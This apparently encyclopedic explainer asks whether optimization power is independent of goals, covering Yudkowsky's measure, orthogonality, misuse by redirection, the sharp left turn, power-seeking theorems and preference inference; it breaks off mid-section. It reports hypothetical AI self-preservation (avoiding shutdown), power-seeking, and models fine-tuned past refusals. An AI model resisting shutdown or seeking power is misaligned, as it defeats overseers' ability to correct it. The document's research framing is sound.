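# Can optimization power be measured independently of the goal it serves?

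## What would it mean for optimization power not to depend on the goal?

Optimization power measures how far a process pushes outcomes up a preference ordering, compared with chance or some default course of events. A strong chess program has a lot of it when the ordering ranks wins above draws and draws above losses, because random moves almost never beat a competent opponent. The term comes from writing about artificial intelligence, but it applies to anything that moves the world toward a particular sort of outcome, including natural selection or a crew building a house.

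People who use the term "optimization power" often treat it as a property of the system alone, as horsepower is a property of an engine. On this view, a system that is good at reaching one goal would be about as good at reaching another of comparable difficulty. The rival view is that a system optimizes well only for goals that suit its training and its learned concepts, meaning the features and categories it uses to represent the world. A measure or ability is goal-neutral if its value stays the same when we replace the goal with another of comparable difficulty. Whether optimization power is goal-neutral is several questions, and answering one may not settle the others.

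### Agents, goals and training

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that interacts with an environment, which is everything outside the agent that its actions can affect. At each step the agent receives an observation. Its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions given what it has observed, then picks the next action. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. The value function gives that expected total for an agent that starts in a particular state s and follows a particular policy π:

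V_π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ], starting from s₀ = s

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which is immediate performance, from value, which is performance in the long run. A chess player who gives up a queen to force checkmate three moves later gets no reward for the sacrifice, but the resulting position has a very high value.

A goal is the preference ordering or reward function over outcomes that an agent optimizes. It is separate from the environment the agent acts in. Playing chess to lose instead of to win changes the goal but not the environment, whereas switching from chess to Go changes the environment. Murphy likewise distinguishes multi-goal learning, where only the goal varies, from multi-task learning, where the environment's response to actions can also vary.

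Some agents also have a world model, a part that predicts what follows from their actions. Model-based algorithms use a world model, while model-free algorithms learn a policy directly by trial and error. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a world model has to capture only the properties of reality that matter for its purpose.

Suppose someone replaces the reward function but leaves the environment unchanged. The world model's predictions stay just as accurate, though they may leave out things that matter to the new goal. The value function is now wrong because it adds up the old rewards, and the policy may perform poorly because it was trained to collect them. Much of the dispute about goal-neutral power is therefore about which parts of a trained system contain its competence.

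The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how language models acquire their abilities in stages. During pretraining, developers feed a neural network enormous quantities of text, images or audio, and the network gradually forms abstract features that represent the data. The result is a base model. Developers can then fine-tune that model, which means training it further, on examples or by reward, to change what it does. For example, a developer might train a general model further on a large collection of radiological images. Reinforcement learning at this stage means giving the model positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. A user can then add a goal by typing an instruction. Fine-tuning and instructions are both ways of redirecting a system, that is, giving an existing system a new goal. A more invasive way is to change the system's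 internals directly.

### Yudkowsky's measure

In *Optimization* (September 2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a way to put a number on optimization, using a Toyota Corolla as his example. Only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange the car's atoms produce a vehicle of any kind, and nearly every reshuffling of the air conditioner's parts produces a car without a working air conditioner. The designers hit a very small target in a very large space, and Yudkowsky measures optimization by how small that target is.

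To calculate it, one first needs a measure on the space of possible outcomes, which for a finite space can be a simple count. One then collects every outcome that the process's preference ordering ranks at least as high as the outcome achieved, ties included, and divides by the size of the whole space. The negative base-2 logarithm of that share gives the power in bits:

power = −log₂ ( outcomes ranked at least as high as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes )

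Each additional bit halves the share. Twenty bits correspond to a target of about one in a million.

A plain count treats all outcomes as equally likely without optimization, which they seldom are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore replaces the count with a default probability distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing or took some default action. The score is then the negative logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. For actions with uncertain results, the post averages the scores of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability under the action.

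Both versions take a preference ordering as an input. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a second post from October 2008, Yudkowsky says the calculation requires both the ordering and the measure on outcomes. Without an ordering, "at least as good" doesn't define a set of outcomes to count.

Measured optimization power can depend heavily on the preference ordering. For example, suppose a process brings about one outcome, x, out of 1,024 possible outcomes with equal weight. Three observers score the result, each with a different preference ordering.

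| Rank of x in the ordering | Outcomes at least as good as x | Share of all outcomes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| 256th | 256 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| 1,024th (last) | 1,024 | 1 | 0 bits |

The physical event is identical in all three rows. The ordering alone moves the score from the top of the scale to the bottom.

Changing the default also changes the score. If x still ranks first but would have come about half the time anyway, the score drops from 10 bits to 1. The goal also limits the maximum score. If it ranks 512 of the 1,024 outcomes as equally good and the other 512 as equally bad, no process can score more than 1 bit, because half of all outcomes tie for best. The definition of "goal-neutral" therefore has to mention comparable difficulty, because a drop from 10 bits to 1 between two goals may reflect a difference between the goals rather than a weakness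 in the system.

The score also leaves out several things people usually have in mind when they call a system powerful, including the time, resources and attempts it needs. A reader's comment under *Optimization* pointed out that if one ignores these, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky had already suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. He also described intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than the number of bits scored in any single domain.

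A preference ordering also omits how much better one outcome is than another, so the second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this with utility functions, which assign numbers to outcomes, but none of the utility-based measures it examines has all the desired properties.

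Another objection, from the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, imagines two buttons. One produces the best possible world by the agent's standards, and the other produces a taco. Pressing the first scores far more bits, although both are equally easy to press. The objection is fair if the bits are supposed to describe the agent. But they describe a result relative to an ordering and a default, and a favorable environment can supply most of that result. Drawing a conclusion about the system from the score for one result takes a further argument, and claims of independence from the goal are made at that step.

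### Four claims of independence

Since the ordering is part of the formula, "optimization power does not depend on the goal" cannot sensibly mean that a given outcome earns the same score under every ordering. It can mean any of four other things:

- *Design independence*: for each goal, somebody could build some capable agent that pursues it.
- *Run-time independence*: one given system can switch goals while it is running.
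- *Retraining independence*: one given system can take on a new goal through further training that costs little compared with its original training.
- *Measurement independence*: an observer can measure how powerfully a system optimizes without knowing its goal.

Design independence is a claim about the range of possible agents. It is the kind of independence closest to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It could be true even if each goal required a different agent, so it leaves open whether any single agent can change goals.

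AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, shows that a general learning algorithm can produce players that are each specialized for one game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the algorithm, given only the rules and starting from random play, reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours. But it produced a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, and that people designed different input and output layers by hand for each game.

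The illustration is imperfect because chess and Go differ in environment as well as in goal. In a cleaner, hypothetical case, one network learns a policy for winning at chess and another learns a policy for losing, with the same board and rules. Both may be excellent, but neither has an input through which a user could tell it to do the opposite. In Murphy's notation, an ordinary policy π(a | s) chooses an action a from the state s alone, while a goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) also takes the goal g as an input. Even if someone can build a good ordinary policy for every goal, none of those policies takes a goal as an input.

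Millidge (2023) argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* that, in real learning systems, a policy learned for one reward function may be very bad for another, whereas a planner that keeps its world model separate from its reward function can switch reward functions. Millidge therefore distinguishes orthogonality in design from orthogonality at run time.

Run-time independence also constrains a system's internals in a way that design independence does not. *General agents contain world models* (2025) treats a general agent as a goal-conditioned policy with bounded regret (shortfall from the best achievable performance) across a large set of simple goals, such as steering the environment into a chosen state. The paper proves that any such agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if the set of goals is diverse enough, but the theorem does not cover agents that serve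 only one goal.

A system that can change goals while running may still be hard to retrain for other goals. A system that accepted any goal at run time would never need retraining to change its goal. Less general systems accept only a limited range of goals, and how easily they switch within that range is little evidence of how hard it would be to give them a goal outside it. Suppose a route planner accepts a new destination in a second, but its owner now wants the quietest route instead of the fastest. If its maps contain no noise data, someone has to measure the noise on every street, which could take as much work as making the original maps. Similarly, a trained agent might follow any instruction phrased in terms of concepts it has learned, but need extensive new training for a goal those concepts don't cover.

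The reverse implication also fails, because a network that can be given a new goal with an afternoon of fine-tuning may be unable to change goals between training runs.

Easy retraining does not help an observer who does not know the system's goal. Whoever retrains a system supplies the examples or the reward function, and can therefore score the system before and after against a known ordering. The claim of measurement independence concerns an observer who lacks this knowledge. Shown only the outcome x from the case with 1,024 outcomes, such an observer cannot tell whether the process scored 10 bits or none. If anyone could have redirected the system an hour earlier, the observer's task is harder, because there are more goals the system might now be pursuing.

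Measurement independence is a separate question from the other three claims because it concerns what an observer can find out, while they concern what builders, users and trainers can do. Two examples from Flint (2020), *The ground of optimization*, show that a system that is easy to measure may be hard to redirect, and vice versa. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends toward a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, even when disturbed on the way. A ball in a valley meets this definition. Someone who knows nothing about it beforehand can push it a few times, see where it comes to rest, and estimate how large a push it can absorb, but microscopic changes to the ball or the valley generally won't make it roll to a different place. In a robot that carries a vase to a fixed spot, changing a few memory registers can set a new destination, but an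 observer who sees the robot only once, before it reaches the spot, may have no idea where it is taking the vase. Flint calls the ability to be redirected this way retargetability and lists it separately from robustness, the range of disturbances that a system can withstand.

Even with the ball, the observer relies on a goal. The observer infers a resting place from the pushes, then uses it as the standard of success. Yudkowsky similarly advises an observer who doesn't know a mind's preferences to infer the preference ordering from some of the evidence, use that ordering to estimate the mind's power, and test both by predicting further outcomes. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a difficulty for such judgments by distinguishing being optimized toward a goal from having the capacity to reach it. A poor result may come from a weak optimizer or from a strong one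 pursuing a different goal.

Run-time and retraining independence also don't specify how well the system performs after it switches goals. Suppose a system scores 10 bits on one goal and, after someone redirects it, 3 bits on another goal of equal difficulty. The redirection worked in that the system now pursues the new goal, but its optimization power was not goal-neutral. An experiment on redirection therefore has to report both the resources the switch took and how much optimization power the system had afterward.

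## Which arguments about AI risk need goal-neutral optimization power?

The best-known claim about ability and goals in AI is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant planner could therefore devote every plan to counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote he adds that the thesis concerns logical possibility. Giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might be hard in practice, even for people who knew how to build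 the intelligence.

Armstrong's draft paper *General purpose intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis. It claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any goal, provided the goal is simple enough to process and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. It makes no claim about what happens as an agent's intelligence or goals change over time. The argument starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that maximizes whatever utility function it is given. No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines an agent with comparable resources designing a smaller agent that could exist in our world and would serve the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis has to name a goal for which both this designer and a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail to build such an agent. This puts the burden of proof on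 the skeptic, but it does not show that the designer would succeed.

### Weak and strong orthogonality

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, distinguishes weak and strong forms of the thesis. If aliens credibly offered people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip people made, people would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. They would ask how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces many. If people can answer those questions for pay, an agent could answer them because it wants paperclips.

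According to the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, some possible agent optimizes for paperclips. According to the strong form, this agent also need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself. The only difficulty in its thinking is finding policies that lead to many paperclips.

Strong orthogonality ties the difficulty of the agent to the difficulty of the goal, so some goals remain out of reach. Arbital's example is making the SHA512 hash of a description of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. SHA512 is a cryptographic function that turns any input into a 512-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that yields a chosen number. People could not reach this goal however much the aliens paid, so an agent's failure to reach it would not be evidence against strong orthogonality.

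Whether the strong form is true also depends on how much inefficiency it allows. In the comments under Arbital's entry, Yudkowsky suggested counting orthogonality as true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equal resources. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had assumed a stricter standard, that the efficiency must approach 100% as systems become more sophisticated. Even if 50% efficiency were enough, he would call the thesis "very likely" but thought 99% confidence in it too high.

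### From a possible agent to an actual system

Both forms are claims about which agents could exist. Arbital explicitly denies that every architecture suits every goal, and gives the example of AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI. AIXI-tl's goal can only be a direct function of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would not be easy to rework the architecture so that its goal depended on how many large diamonds exist, whatever its sensors register.

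Orthogonality is thus a form of design independence. That is enough for its defenders' main aim, which is to rebut the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out the right values by itself. One possible agent that is highly intelligent and has terrible goals is a counterexample. The rebuttal would still hold under some failures of design independence. Armstrong distinguishes incompleteness, where people could never build a superintelligence with certain goals, from convergence, where every superintelligence they built would have one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness would make orthogonality false but could leave many harmful goals possible. Intelligence would guarantee good behavior only if there were convergence on benign goals.

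Other arguments about AI risk go from "a capable agent with this goal could exist" to "this system's ability would serve any goal it ended up with or was given". The second claim does not follow from the first, as the example of separate networks for winning and losing at chess showed.

This step is easy to miss in the thought experiments because they are about people. The people who accept the aliens' offer already exist and switch to paperclips without retraining, so they have run-time independence for that goal before the argument begins. Armstrong observes that someone holding a gun to a person's head could make that person do almost anything without changing their intelligence or ability. But the person may still perform very unevenly across tasks, since a threat does not make a violinist a competent surgeon.

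Armstrong turns the example into a design for an AI. A simple subroutine takes the gunman's role, checking progress toward a goal and punishing the rest of the system when there is too little. Such an AI would pursue its assigned goal only as well as the threatened part could, so the design shows how to attach a new goal to an existing ability without making that ability more general.

### Misuse by redirection

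One argument that depends on the further step is about misuse. A developer trains a capable model for useful work, and someone else uses it to cause harm. If that person can type the harmful goal as an instruction, the argument relies on run-time independence. If the model refuses and the person fine-tunes it until it complies, the argument relies on retraining independence. In either case, the system has to keep enough of its optimization power after the change, because a system that pursues the harmful goal badly may do little damage.

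For misuse to be a risk, however, ability has to carry over only to the goals that malicious people have, and many of those are close to goals that developers deliberately train for. For example, a program that finds software flaws so that its owners can repair them has already done much of the work of an attack. It could be dangerous even if it were hopeless at unrelated goals, such as making paperclips.

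If run-time independence failed, the danger would come from people who could afford to retrain a system. If retraining also cost about as much as training from scratch, it would come from people with the resources to build their own. Design independence does not protect against them, since it implies that somebody could build a capable agent for a harmful goal.

Some proposals for making AI safer also rely on optimization power being independent of the goal. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has proposed redirecting the search process inside a trained network toward a better goal, which would help only if the network kept its optimization power after the change. Armstrong similarly describes replacing "saving lives" with "maximising paperclips" in a mind that has the goals of a devoted charity worker, though he calls the idea speculative.

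### Capabilities that generalize further than alignment

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts that an AI will at some point begin to work well far outside the situations it trained on, and will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. Soares also predicts that its alignment, meaning its pursuit of what its developers intended, will not carry over with its abilities. Soares calls this transition a "sharp left turn".

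His central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection produced hunger and sexual desire because they helped genes spread. Once humans could reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes. Soares expects something similar to happen to a fictional company that trains its AI in many games and simulations. The AI pursues objectives that its operators state in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and refrains from strip-mining in Minecraft. After the transition, its habits of accurate reasoning carry over to new domains, but its willingness to accept shutdown does not.

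Soares attributes the difference to the structure of what the AI learns. Systems can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and act effectively from many different training tasks, much as the same arithmetic applies to many different piles of apples. Training therefore keeps pulling systems toward those lessons, as if they were sliding into a well. The well has "a free parameter", which is what the system optimizes for, and no comparable pull draws that parameter toward the developers' goals. The new abilities also work against the developers' safeguards, because a capable agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown.

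*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes a related argument about neural networks. Training favors simple solutions, and according to the post, this bias helps "acting smart" generalize more than it helps acting in line with human values. On this account, the main obstacle is not that AIs will misunderstand what their supervisors want.

Soares's free parameter is a claim of independence, but the kind of independence depends on how the system comes to have the wrong goal. If the system had the wrong goal all along and behaved well only while it was weak, the argument requires only that ordinary training can build strong abilities around an unintended goal. This is design independence restricted to the designs that training finds. If the goal instead changes during further training, the abilities developed under the old goal must carry over to the new one, which requires something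 like retraining independence.

If training built skill only for goals close to the ones it rewarded, a system would lose competence as it drifted toward a very strange goal. A version of Soares's worry would remain, because an AI's goal could be close to the intended one and still conflict with it. For example, enjoying food and sex is closely related to what natural selection favored, but people pursue both with great skill in ways that do nothing for their genes.

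Pope (2023) rejects the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. An animal passes on its genes, but almost everything it learned is lost when it dies. Human culture removed that bottleneck by letting each generation teach the next. Pope estimates that a brain updating twice a second would make about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learned persisted, culture would advance roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

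AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove, because they use most of their computing power to train one large model instead of vast numbers of short-lived learners. Pope attributes the breadth of human ability to the growing stock of "training data" that people accumulated through culture, including science. He thinks human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI to suddenly become much more general without a matching expansion of its data. He still thinks fast progress is possible, for example if AIs contribute to AI research, but he expects alignment techniques to mostly keep working through it.

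Pope's objection seriously weakens the historical evidence for a sharp left turn. It weakens the idea of a free parameter less, because Soares also argues from the common structure of useful reasoning, which does not depend on how humans acquired their abilities. But Soares describes no experiment that changes a system's goal and measures how much competence remains. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review, also presents the opposite view, defended by Millidge, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. The review attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous the AI is and how closely people supervise it, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

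### A theorem about retargetable decision-makers

The reason to avoid shutdown is an example of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims, such as survival, are useful for a wide range of final goals, so agents with very different final goals may pursue them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a theorem about when agents tend to pursue such aims.

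Their theorem concerns any procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a utility function or a training algorithm's reward function, and produces a decision. Let p(X | θ) be the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in the set X. In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the set A contains only immediate death by a ghost, while the set B contains eating a cherry and eating an apple, which both require survival.

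A permutation φ reassigns the values in θ, for example by swapping the utility of death with that of the cherry. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some single φ reverses every decision that favors A:

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φ·θ) > p(A | φ·θ)

It is n-fold retargetable if n permutations each do this, all the new parameters are allowed, and no two of them coincide. The theorem then states that, among all the permuted versions of any θ,

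number of versions that favor B ≥ n × number of versions that favor A

The proof is a counting argument. Each version that favors A yields n versions that favor B, and none of these overlap, so at least n times as many versions favor B. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2, and there are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. A utility maximizer chooses death in the two cases where death gets 10, and survives in the other four.

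"Retargetable" is a much weaker property in this theorem than in everyday talk about redirecting an AI. A procedure that picks one of the three outcomes at random ignores its parameter, yet it counts as retargetable because it never favors death over survival. For trained agents, Turner and Tadepalli apply the term to the training process, whereas Flint applied it to a running system. Permuting the reward function and training again produces an agent that does something different, but that agent may itself be impossible to redirect.

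The argument depends on the competence of the training process. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player crosses dangerous rooms and collects items. DQN, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to train an agent that leaves the first room, so no choice of reward for the items can retarget it to the rest of the game. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would train an agent to stay in the first room if a key there earned more than a sword in a later room. Swapping the two rewards and training again would produce an agent that leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

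The theorem therefore requires a limited form of design independence, in which one training method can produce agents that reach different outcomes for different rewards. It does not require run-time independence, retraining independence, or agents that are equally good at every goal. If the method is not retargetable, the theorem does not apply, and Turner and Tadepalli list this among the cases where their results are not concerning. If people can retarget the method only within a limited family of rewards, the theorem can still hold for that family.

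In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) raises several objections to using such theorems as evidence of catastrophic risk. His main target is a 2021 theorem about optimal agents by Turner and colleagues, which Turner and Tadepalli generalize. One objection is that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the system. Counting permutations of a reward function provides little evidence about which reward functions developers will choose. Thorstad imagines someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most permutations of the true moral values would rank something other than helping first, but this gives no reason to expect a reasonably moral agent to harm her.

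He also describes a problem he calls Dreamland. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of states that an agent can never leave, where it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the counting argument implies that most reward functions favor entering it, which would give developers an easy way to make most agents harmless. A defender of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would recognize all those states as much the same and value them similarly. But then the number of states would no longer predict behavior, and the counting argument against shutdown would fail too.

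Thorstad also objects that keeping options open is far from permanently disempowering humanity, and that Turner and Tadepalli's conjecture about advanced agents goes well beyond what they prove. Turner and Tadepalli call the conjecture speculation and acknowledge that their results do not prove that people will build power-seeking AI. Thorstad's objections would hold even if optimization power were perfectly goal-neutral, since most of them concern which goals agents will have and how far they will pursue them. To answer him, a defender would need evidence about the rewards developers actually use and the goals that result.

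### The rival view

On the rival view, much of a trained system's strength consists of concepts, habits and stored results that it acquired because they helped with particular goals. The system does well on a new goal if its concepts express that goal clearly and the goal resembles what training rewarded. It scores fewer bits on an equally difficult goal that depends on distinctions it never learned. This view fits with Pope's claim that generality follows training data, Millidge's argument about policies learned for a single reward function, and Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis, which denies that agents divide cleanly into beliefs and values.

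Christiano has suggested a different limit, according to Arbital, which cautions that it may not be quoting him correctly. Only some tractable goals may remain stable in a powerful system that reflects on itself and retrains its own parts. Goals defined directly on sensory data might be stable because the system could supervise them adequately, while human-friendly goals might not. Christiano gave this possibility significant weight, though he did not consider it the most likely.

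Someone can hold the rival view and accept weak orthogonality, since a brilliant paperclip maximizer may be possible even if no existing language model would become one when told to. On the rival view, redirecting a system takes more effort and preserves less of its power the farther the new goal lies from its training. If power is goal-neutral, that distance should make no difference when the goals are equally difficult. A test therefore needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the system's own performance, or a weakness in the system will be mistaken for difficulty in the goal.

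The main argument against the rival view is that many skills help with almost any goal. Arbital points out that a paperclip maximizer only needs to understand that science will lead to more paperclips, and doesn't need to value science for its own sake. The more a system's ability consists of such general skills, rather than shortcuts for particular goals, the more of it should carry over to a new goal.

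### The 2026 dispute over selection pressure

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that intelligence is "not a neutral engine" that one can attach to an arbitrary goal. The post accepts what it calls logical orthogonality, the view that intelligence does not imply human morality and that strange minds, including a brilliant paperclip maximizer, are possible. It rejects what it calls empirical orthogonality, the claim that arbitrary simple goals remain a plausible result after systems go through realistic training, competition and self-modification.

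Its main argument is that when agents compete and improve themselves in rich environments, selection should favor goals that promote more intelligence, more options and better world models. A paperclip maximizer also has to do extra work that agents with those goals avoid. It has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and it has to resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive. The post predicts that systems devoted to general capability would tend to win.

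Several commenters objected that the orthogonality thesis makes no claim about which goals will arise from competition. One argued that both forms of the thesis concern what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch, and that some goals are obviously more likely than others to emerge from competition. Another replied that the post distinguishes weak from strong orthogonality and disputes only the strong form. A commenter also questioned the selection argument itself, pointing out that ants are very successful because they are well adapted to particular environments.

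The objection succeeds against the argument about selection. A paperclip maximizer could be as capable as its rivals and still be rare, because selection affects which agents exist as well as how powerful they are. None of the four kinds of independence implies that all goals are equally common.

The argument that keeping a simple goal makes an agent less efficient does bear on strong orthogonality. Even by Arbital's account, the thesis would be false if every goal except kindness to sapient life were especially difficult to keep pursuing. The selection-pressure post describes a difficulty of this sort, though it would spare goals that favor intelligence instead of kind ones. If that difficulty exists, design independence could still hold in its weak form, since a paperclip maximizer would be possible but less efficient than an agent that simply sought more capability.

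The post doesn't estimate the size of this handicap. It lists observations that would count against its position, such as increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets even as their concepts change greatly. It also concedes that a system with a simple goal might gain decisive control before selection had time to act. A 5% handicap would satisfy the standard Yudkowsky suggested, and a system that already controlled its rivals could probably withstand it. But a system competing with closely matched rivals over a long period might lose because of the same handicap.

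## Can an observer measure optimization power without knowing the goal?

An observer who sees only a system's behavior has to infer a preference ordering before using Yudkowsky's formula, as he advised. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, does this by looking for a reward function that would explain what an agent does. Most of its methods assume that the agent chooses optimally, or optimally apart from random mistakes. These methods may be good enough for copying an expert driver, but they can't measure how good the driver is because they assume the driver's skill from the start.

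Without that assumption, the observer must infer both what the agent wants and how well it pursues it from a single set of observations.

### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the observations never suffice. They start with an environment that has states, actions and rules for moving between states, but no reward. The agent's policy π picks one action in each state, and every reward lies between −1 and 1. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the observed policy if

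p(R) = π

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner returns π when given R. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Behavior alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three pairs that fit any behavior whatever, which they call degenerate:

- *The indifferent planner with an empty reward*, (p_π, 0). The planner always returns π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
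- *The greedy planner with a reward for obedience*, (p_g, R_π). The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- *The anti-greedy planner with the opposite reward*, (−p_g, −R_π). The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

An agent that can turn left or right at each of 20 junctions has 2²⁰ possible routes, or about a million. If it always turns left, each degenerate pair explains its behavior differently, and Yudkowsky's measure can score the route by each pair's reward function.

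| Account of the agent | Reward for a left turn | Score of the route | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maximizer that likes left | 1 | 20 bits | High |
| A minimizer that dislikes left | −1 | 0 bits | Perverse |
| A device with no goal | 0 | 0 bits | None |

The minimizer and the device both score zero, but for different reasons. The minimizer steers as precisely as the maximizer but ends up on the route its own ordering ranks lowest. The device scores zero because its ordering ranks all routes equally.

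An experiment can reveal more of the agent's policy, but it would not settle the matter. If someone blocked a left-hand passage in the maze, an agent that wanted to reach the left side might look for another way there, while a simple device might keep bumping into the barrier. But Armstrong and Mindermann already give their observer the whole policy, including what the agent would do at every barrier, and all three degenerate pairs still fit it.

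This ambiguity is worse than the usual ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward, for example, changes neither the best policy nor the preference ordering, so that ambiguity is harmless. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments. Neither point helps when the agent might be bad at getting what it wants.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

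When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. An observer could try the same with planners and rewards. To test this idea, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object.

Their argument has two steps. Anyone who has a compatible pair can recover the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes very little extra code. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But a little extra code also turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. It follows that, in any reasonable programming language,

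K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

where K is complexity and c is a small constant. The degenerate pairs are always among the simplest explanations.

Reversing signs causes a further problem. Suppose that (p, R) is the true account of some person. Let −p be the planner that, given any reward function, acts as p would given its negative. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behavior and has a description of nearly the same length. An observer who prefers simpler descriptions therefore cannot distinguish a person who competently pursues what she wants from one who wants the opposite and consistently fails to get it.

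Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account people would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable account of a person has to specify her biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to get such differences right and settle what counts as a mistake, which cultures and individuals disagree about.

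The conjecture is open to doubt. A person's behavior is complicated too, and the shortest program that generates it might contain her real goals and her real ways of planning. In that case the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the true one, because any short program for them would have to include it. A similar trick works in physics, where someone could write the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and have the laws do nothing. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. But the comparison is weak because physicists mostly want predictions, while an observer who knows the whole policy can already predict everything the agent will do and still has to split the policy into a goal and an ability.

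The conjecture matters less for measuring ability than it seems to. If it is true, preferring simpler accounts favors the wrong ones. Even if it is false, the true account may be the simplest by only a few symbols, which is a poor basis for deciding whether an agent is brilliant or has no goal.

People nevertheless judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they could not have learned from observation alone, about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like. An observer has to restrict the possible goals as well as assume rationality. Assuming that every agent is a competent maximizer excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy planners, but the reward for obedience still fits any behavior, so every agent, and every falling rock, would count as a perfect optimizer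 of its own behavior.

An observer may be able to measure how precisely a person steers without knowing whether she likes or dislikes turning left, though someone who wants to help her has to know. Instead of finding the true goal, the observer can look for any admissible goal that the behavior serves unusually well. Two proposals do this but differ in how they decide which goals are admissible.

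### Charging for the length of the goal

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed several versions of a measure that allows any computable goal but charges for its complexity. In simplified form, the score of a policy π is

score(π) = max over goals U of [ −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as π on U) − K(U) ]

The first term measures, in bits, how much π outperforms random policies on the goal U. For a fixed goal, this is Yudkowsky's measure applied to policies instead of outcomes. The second term, K(U), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the goal. The observer tries every goal and keeps the best result.

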